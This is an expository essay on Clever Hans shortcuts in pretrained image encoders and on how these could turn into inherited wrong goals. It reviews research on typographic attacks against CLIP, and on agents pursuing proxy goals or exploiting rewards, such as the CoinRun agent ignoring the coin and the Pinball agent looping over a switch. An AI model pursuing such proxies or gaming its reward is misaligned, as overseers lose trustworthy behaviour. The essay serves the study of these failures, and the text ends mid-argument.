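# Clever Hans features in pretrained models and the inheritance of wrong goals

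## Shortcuts, pretrained models and the argument in outline

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that reach right answers through a cue irrelevant to the task, such as a printed label on an X-ray. The problem has grown since developers began building many products on one pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large, general body of data. All of those products could inherit the model's reliance on a misleading cue. Some products act in the world instead of classifying images, and these could inherit a wrong goal.

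### The horse

Hans belonged to a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, who showed him free of charge in a courtyard. The horse answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28 and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. He also answered strangers while his owner was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none.

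The psychologist Oskar Pfungst began systematic experiments that October. *Clever Hans* (1911), the English translation of his 1907 book, describes how he first varied what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the number shown on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody else present could see it. For sums, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that the horse's tiredness or bad mood could not explain the difference.

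He then varied what Hans could see. In the 35 trials where large blinders certainly hid the questioner, Hans gave two correct answers (6%). In 56 trials with the blinders on but the questioner in view, Hans was right 89% of the time. (Popular accounts often attribute these two percentages to the other experiment, which varied whether the questioner knew the answer.) Hans answered accurately when the questioner was up to three and a half metres away, and got nothing right beyond four and a half metres.

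The cue was the questioner's posture. When people asked a question, they bent their head and trunk slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their head up very slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were making either movement. Pfungst confirmed that Hans was responding to these movements by making them on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. This was a crossed test, in which the cue and the intended basis for the answer give different results. At the daily exhibitions the two had always given the same result, so no number of correct answers there could have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or reading posture.

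### Shortcut learning

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. To build one that recognises cows, a developer collects photographs, labels each "cow" or "no cow", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the program should use. Most photographed cows stand on grass, and grass is easy to detect, so the classifier may respond largely to the grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A classifier that relies on grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach, and an image-captioning model with a similar shortcut can describe an empty green hillside as a herd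 of grazing sheep.

The usual way of testing can miss this. A random part of the collected photographs is set aside before training and used to measure accuracy, so the test set has the same mixture of cows and grass as the training set. Suppose one rule answers by the animal and another by the grass, and let ε be the share of photographs from this source on which they disagree. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 photographs contains on average one on which the rules disagree. A larger test set from the same source measures the accuracies more precisely but does not change ε. If grass and cows coincide perfectly in that source, ε is zero and no amount of such testing can distinguish the rules.

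Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this by training a simple network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted both the training data and the test data with the same layout, so nothing in those images showed that the experimenters intended shape to be the rule.

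Real datasets have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier with excellent test accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They used a method that divides the classifier's output among the pixels to show which parts of a picture contributed to it. For many horse photographs, the contribution came mainly from a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and nobody had noticed it until then. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

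Shortcuts have more serious consequences in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that a pneumonia classifier generalized poorly to hospitals outside its training data. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, it could then guess the diagnosis fairly well with little information from the lungs.

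A Clever Hans feature is a property of the input that supports correct outputs on the available data but is not properly relevant to the task and fails when conditions change. In all these examples the damage stays within one classifier, but with pretraining it can spread further.

### One encoder, three products

Most developers now build an image classifier by adapting a model that someone else has trained on broad data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) named these "foundation models"; they are also called base models. The initial training on broad data is called pretraining. It mostly needs no human labels, because the training task comes from the data itself. A language model learns to fill in a missing word. An image model may learn to recognise that two cut-outs come from the same photograph, or to match photographs with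 their captions. Without the need for labelling, the datasets can be very large. Meta trained its image model DINOv3 on 1.7 billion images.

DINOv3 is an image encoder, a program that turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers, *z* = *E*(*x*), called the picture's representation. The list commonly contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The later parts of a system compute their output only from the representation, so two pictures with nearly the same representation will get nearly the same output, however different they look to a person.

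Suppose three firms download the same encoder. A hospital supplier uses it in a program that flags chest X-rays for pneumonia, a farming company in a camera system that counts cows, and a warehouse operator in a robot that picks out damaged parcels and carries them to a repair bench. None has the data or the money to train its own encoder. This arrangement is common. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents its encoder as a single component that can be used unchanged for many different tasks. According to Meta AI's announcement, also titled *DINOv3* (2025), the World Resources Institute uses the encoder to detect tree loss in satellite images, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses the previous version in building exploration robots for Mars.

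Each firm can adapt the encoder in two main ways, both defined in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). In frozen-feature transfer, which the paper calls linear probing, the firm leaves the encoder as it is and trains only a new last layer. For the X-ray program, this layer can multiply each number in the representation by a weight, add the results and a constant to get *s* = *w*·*z* + *b*, and report pneumonia if *s* is above zero. If the representation has 2,048 numbers, the supplier has only 2,049 values to learn.

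Because the last layer is so small, much depends on the encoder. If two X-rays have the same representation, no choice of *w* and *b* can separate them, even if a radiologist could easily tell them apart. The size of the numbers in *z* also matters, because under the usual training rule each example changes a weight in proportion to the corresponding number in *z*. A property that produces large numbers therefore tends to gain influence over the output sooner than one that produces small numbers.

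Full fine-tuning starts from the encoder's pretrained weights and adjusts them, together with the last layer, on the firm's examples. The three firms end up with three different encoders, and how far each has moved from the shared starting point depends on the firm's data and settings. *DinoDental* (2026), which compares ways to adapt DINOv3 to dental images, sets the encoder's learning rate during full fine-tuning to a tenth of the rate for the new parts, which keeps the encoder closer to its pretrained weights. The paper also tests LoRA, an intermediate method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices inserted among them.

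### The argument

Suppose the encoder responds strongly to printed text. X-rays often carry printed letters, cows wear numbered ear tags, and parcels have labels. The argument that such a fault matters far beyond one product has four premises.

1. A representation can hold Clever Hans features. Two X-rays from patients with pneumonia might come out similar because both have letters in the corner, with the lungs contributing little. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, report similarities of this sort in several image encoders.

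2. Some of these features survive fine-tuning. The hospital supplier trains the model further on its own X-rays, and afterwards the output still depends on the letters. If the supplier froze the encoder, the text feature is still in the representation by construction, and the premise then concerns whether the new last layer gives it weight.

3. What survives can set what a system pursues, and not only how it labels. Most damaged parcels in the robot's training may have carried a printed returns sticker. In a new warehouse the robot might then search out parcels with stickers and carry them to the bench with perfect skill, intact ones included. The name for competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions is goal misgeneralization.

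4. A shared base model makes the resulting failures numerous and alike. The three firms have never met, yet all three products could go wrong over printed text. Bommasani and colleagues put the premise in its strongest form when they write that all the adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model.

Somebody should therefore inspect the base model rather than rely only on tests of the finished products. Each firm will probably test on data from the source that supplied its training examples, where stickers still go with damage and letters with pneumonia, so each product may pass even if it relies on these shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues give a second reason, which is that developers who correct a fault in the products have to do so again for every new task, whereas a correction in the base model benefits existing and future products. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues,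 2026) makes a similar case for medical images and offers software that searches representations for shortcuts before a system goes into use.

The premises require different kinds of evidence, so the following sections take them in turn before discussing inspection. The links between the premises matter as much as the premises themselves, because the conclusion about inherited goals requires the same feature to be present at every step. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a Pinball video game. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball ran over the switch indefinitely, without using the flippers. This is a shortcut in a system that acts, but the network learned it by playing the game, and the argument requires a case in which the misleading feature was already in the base model.

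Inspection also requires an assumption that is not among the four premises, that an inspector can recognise a harmful feature before anyone has chosen the task. Sensitivity to printed text is a fault in an encoder for reading X-rays but essential in a robot that sorts parcels by address.

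## What makes a feature of a pretrained model a Clever Hans feature

An encoder that has only been pretrained makes no diagnoses or other predictions to mark right or wrong, but an inspector can examine which images it represents as similar. Kauffmann and colleagues apply the idea of a Clever Hans feature to these similarities: the encoder correctly represents two inputs as similar, but for a reason that will not hold when conditions change. Two X-rays of COVID patients should have similar representations, but if the similarity comes from letters in the corner, a healthy patient's X-ray with the same letters will have a similar representation too.

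### Encoded, dominant, used

An encoder can "have" a Clever Hans feature in several senses. The feature is *encoded* if someone can read it off the representation, *dominant* if it outweighs the proper feature there, and *used* if a finished system's output depends on it.

Encoding is the easiest of these to establish. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a family of encoders that learn by matching pictures with captions. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph in a set of 100 classes, such as "banana" on a picture of a firearm. They then trained a linear probe, a single layer like the one in frozen-feature transfer, to identify the word on the picture. On the final layer of every CLIP model they tested, the probe was right more than 99% of the time. This result alone is no cause for alarm, because a good general encoder should register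 a visible word, and a later layer may give it no weight.

Dominance is harder to interpret, because a feature can matter fully to the output and still take up little of the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros to report two facts at once. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. By the end of training the network got both right every time on new strings. To measure how much of the representation each fact accounted for, they predicted the representation from that fact alone and computed

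R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the representation).

The easy digit had a far larger R² than the hard sum. In a plot of the two directions in which the representations varied most, the strings fell into two clusters, sorted entirely by the easy digit. That plot wrongly suggests that the network ignored the sum. Shifting the representation along the sum's direction flipped the network's answers about the sum without changing its answers about the digit.

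The order of training mattered too, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard sum first. A network can also represent the harder feature more strongly. In one of the image experiments, a common type of network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour sooner.

To show that a system uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and watch the output. The mislabelled photographs allow this test on CLIP, which can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's representation with those of the class names. Hufe and colleagues tested five models, which lost 23 to 37 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong word was on the picture. They then switched off the components that attended most to text, among the attention heads, which gather information from different places in the picture. Switching off at most a tenth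 of the heads raised accuracy on the mislabelled photographs by 17 to 22 points.

### Tracing a similarity to its parts

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for dominance with a method called BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, had devised. It starts from the dot product, a common score for the similarity of two representations. One multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

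*s* = *z*·*z*′ = Σₖ *z*ₖ*z*′ₖ

A hypothetical encoder represents each photograph with only two numbers, one for text and one for fish. One photograph gets (text 3, fish 0.5) and another gets (text 3, fish 0.4). Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 9.2, of which text supplies 9, or 98%. Removing the text from the second photograph lowers the similarity to 0.2, though neither fish has changed. A photograph with the text but no fish, (3, 0), has a similarity of 9 with the first photograph.

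The numbers in a real representation have no such names, so BiLRP goes back to the pixels. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on the horse photographs. LRP takes one number *z*ₖ and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a unit's share among the units feeding into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until it arrives at the picture. The result is a relevance map, which assigns to each region *i* of the picture an amount *R*ₖ(*i*). BiLRP computes these maps for every number in the representation and for both pictures. For each pair made of a region *i* in the first picture and a region *j* in the second, it then sums the products of the maps:

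*B*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *R*ₖ(*i*) *R*′ₖ(*j*)

A pair of regions gets a high score only if both regions contributed to the same numbers. If each map adds up to its own *z*ₖ, the scores of all the pairs add up to Σₖ *z*ₖ*z*′ₖ, which is the similarity. Suppose that in the two fish photographs the text number comes wholly from a caption and the fish number wholly from the fish. The pair of captions scores 9, the pair of fish scores 0.2, and a caption paired with a fish scores 0.

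Eberle and colleagues proved that the scores add up exactly for networks whose units output zero for any negative input and have no added constants. Most encoders used in practice have such constants, so the division is approximate. Eberle and colleagues also tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to count the matches between two strings of six digits, and BiLRP picked out the matching digits more accurately than three simpler methods.

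BiLRP revealed unexpected sources of similarity in VGG-16, an older image network. Successive video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick came out similar partly because of the stationary corner flag. Two scanned astronomical tables with identical contents matched partly on their borders. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts BiLRP to language models, so the method can also be applied to text.

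A BiLRP map shows where a similarity comes from, but a person has to decide whether the highlighted patch is "text" or "a face". The map also doesn't show what a last layer will do. With weights (0, 10) and a constant of −4.5, a last layer would separate the two fish photographs by fish alone, giving them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Training may well not produce these weights if text also predicts the label, because under the usual update rule the first photograph changes the weight on text six times as much as the weight on fish.

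### COVID, trucks and fish

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues conclude in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2025) that such effects are widespread in models trained without labels. The experiments and figures that follow come from the 2024 preprint of the paper.

The medical experiment used PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model trained further on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues kept this encoder fixed and trained a last layer to detect COVID in chest X-rays. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID images were scarce, they combined two collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predated the pandemic and contained only negatives. The other, hosted on GitHub, came from many sources and contained all the COVID cases and some negatives.

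The classifier scored 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images it scored 75.2% and wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the negatives. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID images to text-like annotations. In LRP maps of the finished classifier, annotations counted as evidence for COVID, while marks in the upper right corner counted against it. The annotations on the GitHub negatives differed from those on the NIH negatives, which would explain why the classifier got so many of the GitHub negatives wrong.

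The other two experiments used CLIP itself and two other general-purpose encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching cut-outs of the same photograph. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a last layer on each encoder to tell apart eight kinds of truck in the first experiment and sixteen kinds of fish in the second. For comparison, they included a network with the same architecture that had learned from labels.

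Some photographs of garbage trucks had a logo with lettering in the lower left corner. BiLRP showed that CLIP represented two such photographs as similar because of the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins did so because of the truck. The experimenters then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, so that it no longer distinguished garbage trucks from other classes. In the fish photographs, all three encoders based similarity on the people holding the fish, CLIP on their faces and SimCLR and Barlow Twins on their bodies. To test the effect of this, the experimenters kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes, so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species.

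| Accuracy (%) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

For the trucks, they also tried to repair the encoder itself. An early layer of CLIP produces a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. They removed the maps that responded most to text. Removing one map raised accuracy on the pictures with logos from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures was then 85.2%. With ten maps removed, accuracy was 85.0% on both sets. With twenty removed, it was 81.2% on both, so the logo still didn't reduce accuracy, but the encoder had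 lost information useful for recognizing trucks.

### Where the cues come from

The preprint attributes these cues less to faults in the data than to the training methods. SimCLR takes two random cut-outs of a photograph, changes their colours and blurs them, and adjusts the encoder so that the two have similar representations while cut-outs from other photographs differ. For cut-outs *a* and *b* from the same photograph, the quantity that training reduces is

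−log [ exp(*s*(*a*, *b*)/τ) / Σ꜀ exp(*s*(*a*, *c*)/τ) ]

where *s* is similarity, *c* runs over *b* and the cut-outs from other photographs, and τ is a constant. The formula rewards any feature that makes *a* resemble *b* more than it resembles the rest. An angler in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both cut-outs, and matching the angler is then enough. Once the quantity is close to zero, training has little reason to strengthen the representation of the fish. A logo in a corner often falls outside one of the cut-outs, which would explain why SimCLR and Barlow Twins hardly respond to it.

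CLIP is trained to pick out the caption that belongs to a picture. Words printed in the picture often help, since they may name what the caption names, and a recognisable face may help too. Text and faces therefore become prominent in CLIP's representation of the picture.

These explanations fit the results, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because CLIP also learned from different data, captioned pictures from the internet. An earlier study from the same group, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to holding the data fixed. It gave three kinds of detector the same photographs of factory products and asked which products were defective. Its Clever Hans score was the accuracy of detection minus the accuracy of the explanation (how well the pixels behind the verdict matched the real defect). Each detector had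 its highest Clever Hans score on a different product (wood, bottles or toothbrushes). One detector used features from a pretrained network, but the other two had seen only the factory pictures, and they also went wrong in different places.

The later preprint uses the same products to measure how much such a cue can harm a detector's performance. One simple detector flags an item whose pixels differ from those of the most similar flawless items. On five product types, its F1 score (a measure combining false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) was 0.92, but it relied partly on fine pixel noise all over the picture. When the experimenters switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, which if anything improved them, the noise disappeared. The detector's score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The score of PatchCore, a stronger detector built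 on a fixed pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring every picture before training and testing raised the simple detector's score on the smoother pictures to 0.93 and PatchCore's to 0.96.

### How well the evidence holds up

The truck result is the most convincing of the set. Pasting on the logo is a crossed test for every truck that isn't a garbage truck, and it lowered only CLIP's accuracy. The drop was modest, at 18 more errors in 400 pictures, but the errors were of the kind the explanation predicts. Of CLIP's 78 mistakes on the pictures with logos, 43 (55%) were the answer "garbage truck", compared with under 15% for the other encoders. Removing the maps that responded to text eliminated the drop in accuracy.

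The COVID result is weaker evidence than it appears. The GitHub part of the test set contained only 25 negatives, so the 40% rate represents ten X-rays, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%. The training data is a bigger problem. All 272 COVID images came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negatives came from NIH, so a rule that ignored the lungs and reported COVID for every GitHub image would have been right on 94% of the training set. With almost any encoder that registers the origin of an X-ray, through lettering, contrast or the shape of the frame, training would have pushed the last layer toward that rule. The experiment had no comparison network trained with labels, and no run with the annotations erased. The maps show that the classifier relied on annotations, but not how much of that reliance was due to PubMedCLIP and how much to the way the experimenters assembled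 the data.

The fish result is mixed. The network trained with labels also did worse on photographs with people, falling from 86.2% to 84.2%, and it had an advantage because it had already learned these species from its training labels. SimCLR scored 78.6% with people in the picture and 78.4% without, so people alone can't explain its fall from 82.2%. Barlow Twins is the clear case, with 75.6% against 81.1%. The pattern of errors is evidence against both encoders, however. On the pictures with people, more than 70% of their wrong answers were one of the six species that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

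Kauffmann and colleagues use the BiLRP maps as illustrations, printing them for selected pairs of pictures without reporting the share of all pairs in which the cue outweighs the proper feature. They support the maps with plots of whole datasets, in which the X-rays cluster by collection more than by diagnosis and CLIP separates trucks with logos from trucks without. Like the plot of the easy digit, these show that a cue dominates but not that it is used. "Widespread" therefore fairly describes the variety of cues they found, but they do not estimate how often one dominates.

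### Spurious for which task?

Kauffmann and colleagues' definition requires two inputs to be *rightly* similar, and they used labels (COVID, garbage truck, the species of fish) to decide what was right. Those labels belong to tasks, and the main conceptual objection to the idea of a Clever Hans feature is that no feature is spurious until someone chooses a task.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) supports the objection with a review of 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations, recording why the researchers called a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers used the statistical meaning, a correlation without a causal link. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation failed to generalize, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it did harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one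 reason. Whether a correlation is relevant depends on what the developer wants. Whether it generalizes also depends on the developer, who has to say which new conditions matter because no correlation holds in all of them.

One of their examples is a photograph of a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish that is one of the sixteen species in the fish experiment. The dataset has a label for "tench" but not for "angler" or "person", so the person counts as background. Whoever took the photograph probably saw the person as the main subject, and an encoder that matches such pictures by the people in them would be useful for organizing a family photo album.

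Hufe and colleagues measured the conflict between tasks for text. They switched off the heads that carried text, then tested the models on reading words in photographs. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, and for one model it dropped from about 66% to 35.5%. They state that the altered models are unsuitable for applications that benefit from reading text. Kauffmann and colleagues report their pruned encoder's accuracy only on trucks, where it was 85.0%. Pruning repaired that task, but whether it harmed others is unknown.

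In reply to the objection, they concede that strong features for people may be useful in many products, but argue that the suppression of fish features makes every task about fish vulnerable to even a weak correlation between the presence of people and the species of fish. On this view, the fault is the imbalance between the two kinds of features, which could harm a whole family of tasks at once. An inspector could notice the imbalance without knowing which of those tasks a customer will choose.

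The reply is strong, although "suppression" overstates what the experiments measured. Barlow Twins distinguished sixteen kinds of fish with 81.1% accuracy in pictures without people, so its representation encodes a good deal about fish. The experiments support the claim that features of people can dominate features of fish. When the presence of people correlates with species in the training examples, a last layer is liable to rely on the people. A firm with balanced examples might never notice this. The harm to many tasks at once is an inference, since the study tested each encoder on one task per cue.

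Hufe and colleagues give better evidence that the problem is broad. Misleading words lowered CLIP's accuracy on everyday objects, food and aircraft. They also lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for skin lesions, from 84.1% to 62.1% on one melanoma dataset. But a word that names a wrong answer is a harsher test than the incidental lettering in ordinary pictures. Hufe and colleagues also offer a simple remedy for a firm that knows text is irrelevant to its task. A separate program finds and blurs the text in each picture before the picture reaches the encoder. For all five models, this worked better on the mislabelled photographs than switching off heads. The program has to run on every picture, though, and the firm has to know that text is a problem.

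Later parts of a system can also sort relevant text from irrelevant text, because they have access to the question. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 real photographs containing misleading words and tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures by joining an image encoder to a language model. Models with vulnerable encoders were misled most. Using a larger language model made the system both less vulnerable and better at understanding the text, so a system can become less prone to misusing text without its encoder getting worse at reading it. But *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant words still bias CLIP encoders, and that intervening on the encoders alone improves the answers of several current vision-language models.

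Other recent work builds the task into the encoder or the test. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes an instruction in words along with the picture. The instruction can determine whether the encoder represents the object in a photograph or the name of a different object written across it. *QuISE* (2026) presents a defence against misleading text and tests it both on pictures with a misleading word and on pictures where the question can only be answered by reading. It counts the errors the defence corrects separately from the damage it does. On this approach, whether a word is spurious or necessary can depend on the question.

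Inspecting a base model can therefore show that it encodes a feature, how far that feature dominates, and what it outweighs, but calling it a Clever Hans feature requires specifying at least a range of intended tasks. For some features, almost any range is enough. Hardly any product should depend on how a photograph was shrunk, or on which hospital prepared a tissue slide, which pathology encoders also encode. However, a program that detects doctored photographs might need the traces of resizing.

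## When a shortcut counts as a wrong goal

A classifier that responds to the letters on a chest X-ray instead of the lungs gives wrong answers, but the argument about inherited goals requires a system that works competently towards the wrong result. Researchers disagree about whether a misled classifier counts as such a system, and the answer affects how much we can learn about agents from the experiments on image encoders.

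### The coin and the keys

The standard experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Its capabilities may fail to generalize, so that it gets stuck or runs into obstacles. In goal misgeneralization, the agent earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward".

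In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout training, but it was equally consistent with "go right" and "get the coin".

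When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. A similar failure in a maze experiment was harder to fix. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

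In CoinRun, "go right" also coincided with "go to the wall". To separate the two, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor and the critic used the same image network, so one representation supported two different proxies. Nobody could have inferred that the agent would run past the wall from finding that the network detected it.

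The keys-and-chests experiment tested a proxy that is a useful step towards the goal. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which opened one chest, and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The evidence is weaker than for the coin experiment, because Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour and plot the lower reward but do not count how often it occurred.

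### Agents and devices

To support the claim that an agent "appears to optimize" something, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a recorded run τ, the sequence of positions and moves. On one, the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward *R*. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule *d*. Each explanation gives the run a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or rules:

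*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over the rewards *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over the rules *d*

Here η is the weight each reward or rule has before anyone looks at the run. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation, on average, gives its runs the higher probability.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, using runs they constructed themselves. In one set, the goal had moved but the path still took the shortest route from a random start to the old goal square. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced these runs. In another set, the path wandered at random until it met a familiar route and then followed it. For these runs, the probability was only 0.07.

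The result depends on which explanations are available. The agents in this comparison had access to their coordinates, while the devices detected only the kind of square in front of them, so no device could reliably head for a particular place. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In the video games, they inferred the goals informally by watching the agent's behavior and running further tests, such as the permeable wall.

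### A definition that includes classifiers

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a task if the behaviour can be seen as doing that task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in new conditions, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different task and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to contain any representation of a goal.

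One example from Shah and colleagues is Gopher, a language model trained without reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues, and in each one the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer.

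They also list four image classifiers from earlier work. One, meant to tell wolves from huskies, detected snow. Another, for skin tumours, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. They list the goal of the pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues studied as "detect hospital". The fourth, which supposedly recognised criminals, may have detected whether people were smiling. For all four, they list "image feature detection" as the capability that survives in the new conditions.

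The wolf and husky example provides weaker evidence than Shah and colleagues' definition of a wrong goal requires. The classifier detects snow, but that does not show it could quickly learn to tell a wolf from a husky. Showing this would require retraining its last layer on pictures in which snow and wolves do not coincide. If the new layer succeeds, the network already encoded the difference between the animals, and the original classifier did not use it. If the new layer fails, the classifier lacked the capability, and its error was not a wrong goal under that definition.

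Some later work uses the term "goal misgeneralization" even more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data, which would cover nearly every shortcut, although the report's example is the coin agent.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) starts from the training conditions instead of the finished system. Let *U* be the objective used in training and *V* some other objective. The training environment is ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both in every training condition. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it does as well as possible on *U* in the training conditions, but in new conditions does as well as possible on *V* and very badly on *U*.

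A proof shows that ambiguity is enough to create the risk. Suppose a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal *U* and a proxy *V* that diverges sharply from it elsewhere. The method may then produce an agent that pursues *V*. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and experiments are needed to find out whether they favour the proxy.

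Training can leave the goal ambiguous even if it sometimes penalizes the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training in which a small share α of the levels penalizes pursuit of the proxy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Training that stops within α of the best may therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy. The same arithmetic limited the difference in accuracy between the two rules for the cow photographs.

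Friedl and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model that classifies computer code as correct or incorrect, using training labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues add that their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

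### The dispute over classifiers

A Clever Hans classifier has a wrong goal only if "goal" is defined broadly. Under a narrower definition, which reserves the word for systems that steer towards outcomes, the classifier just has a wrong decision rule.

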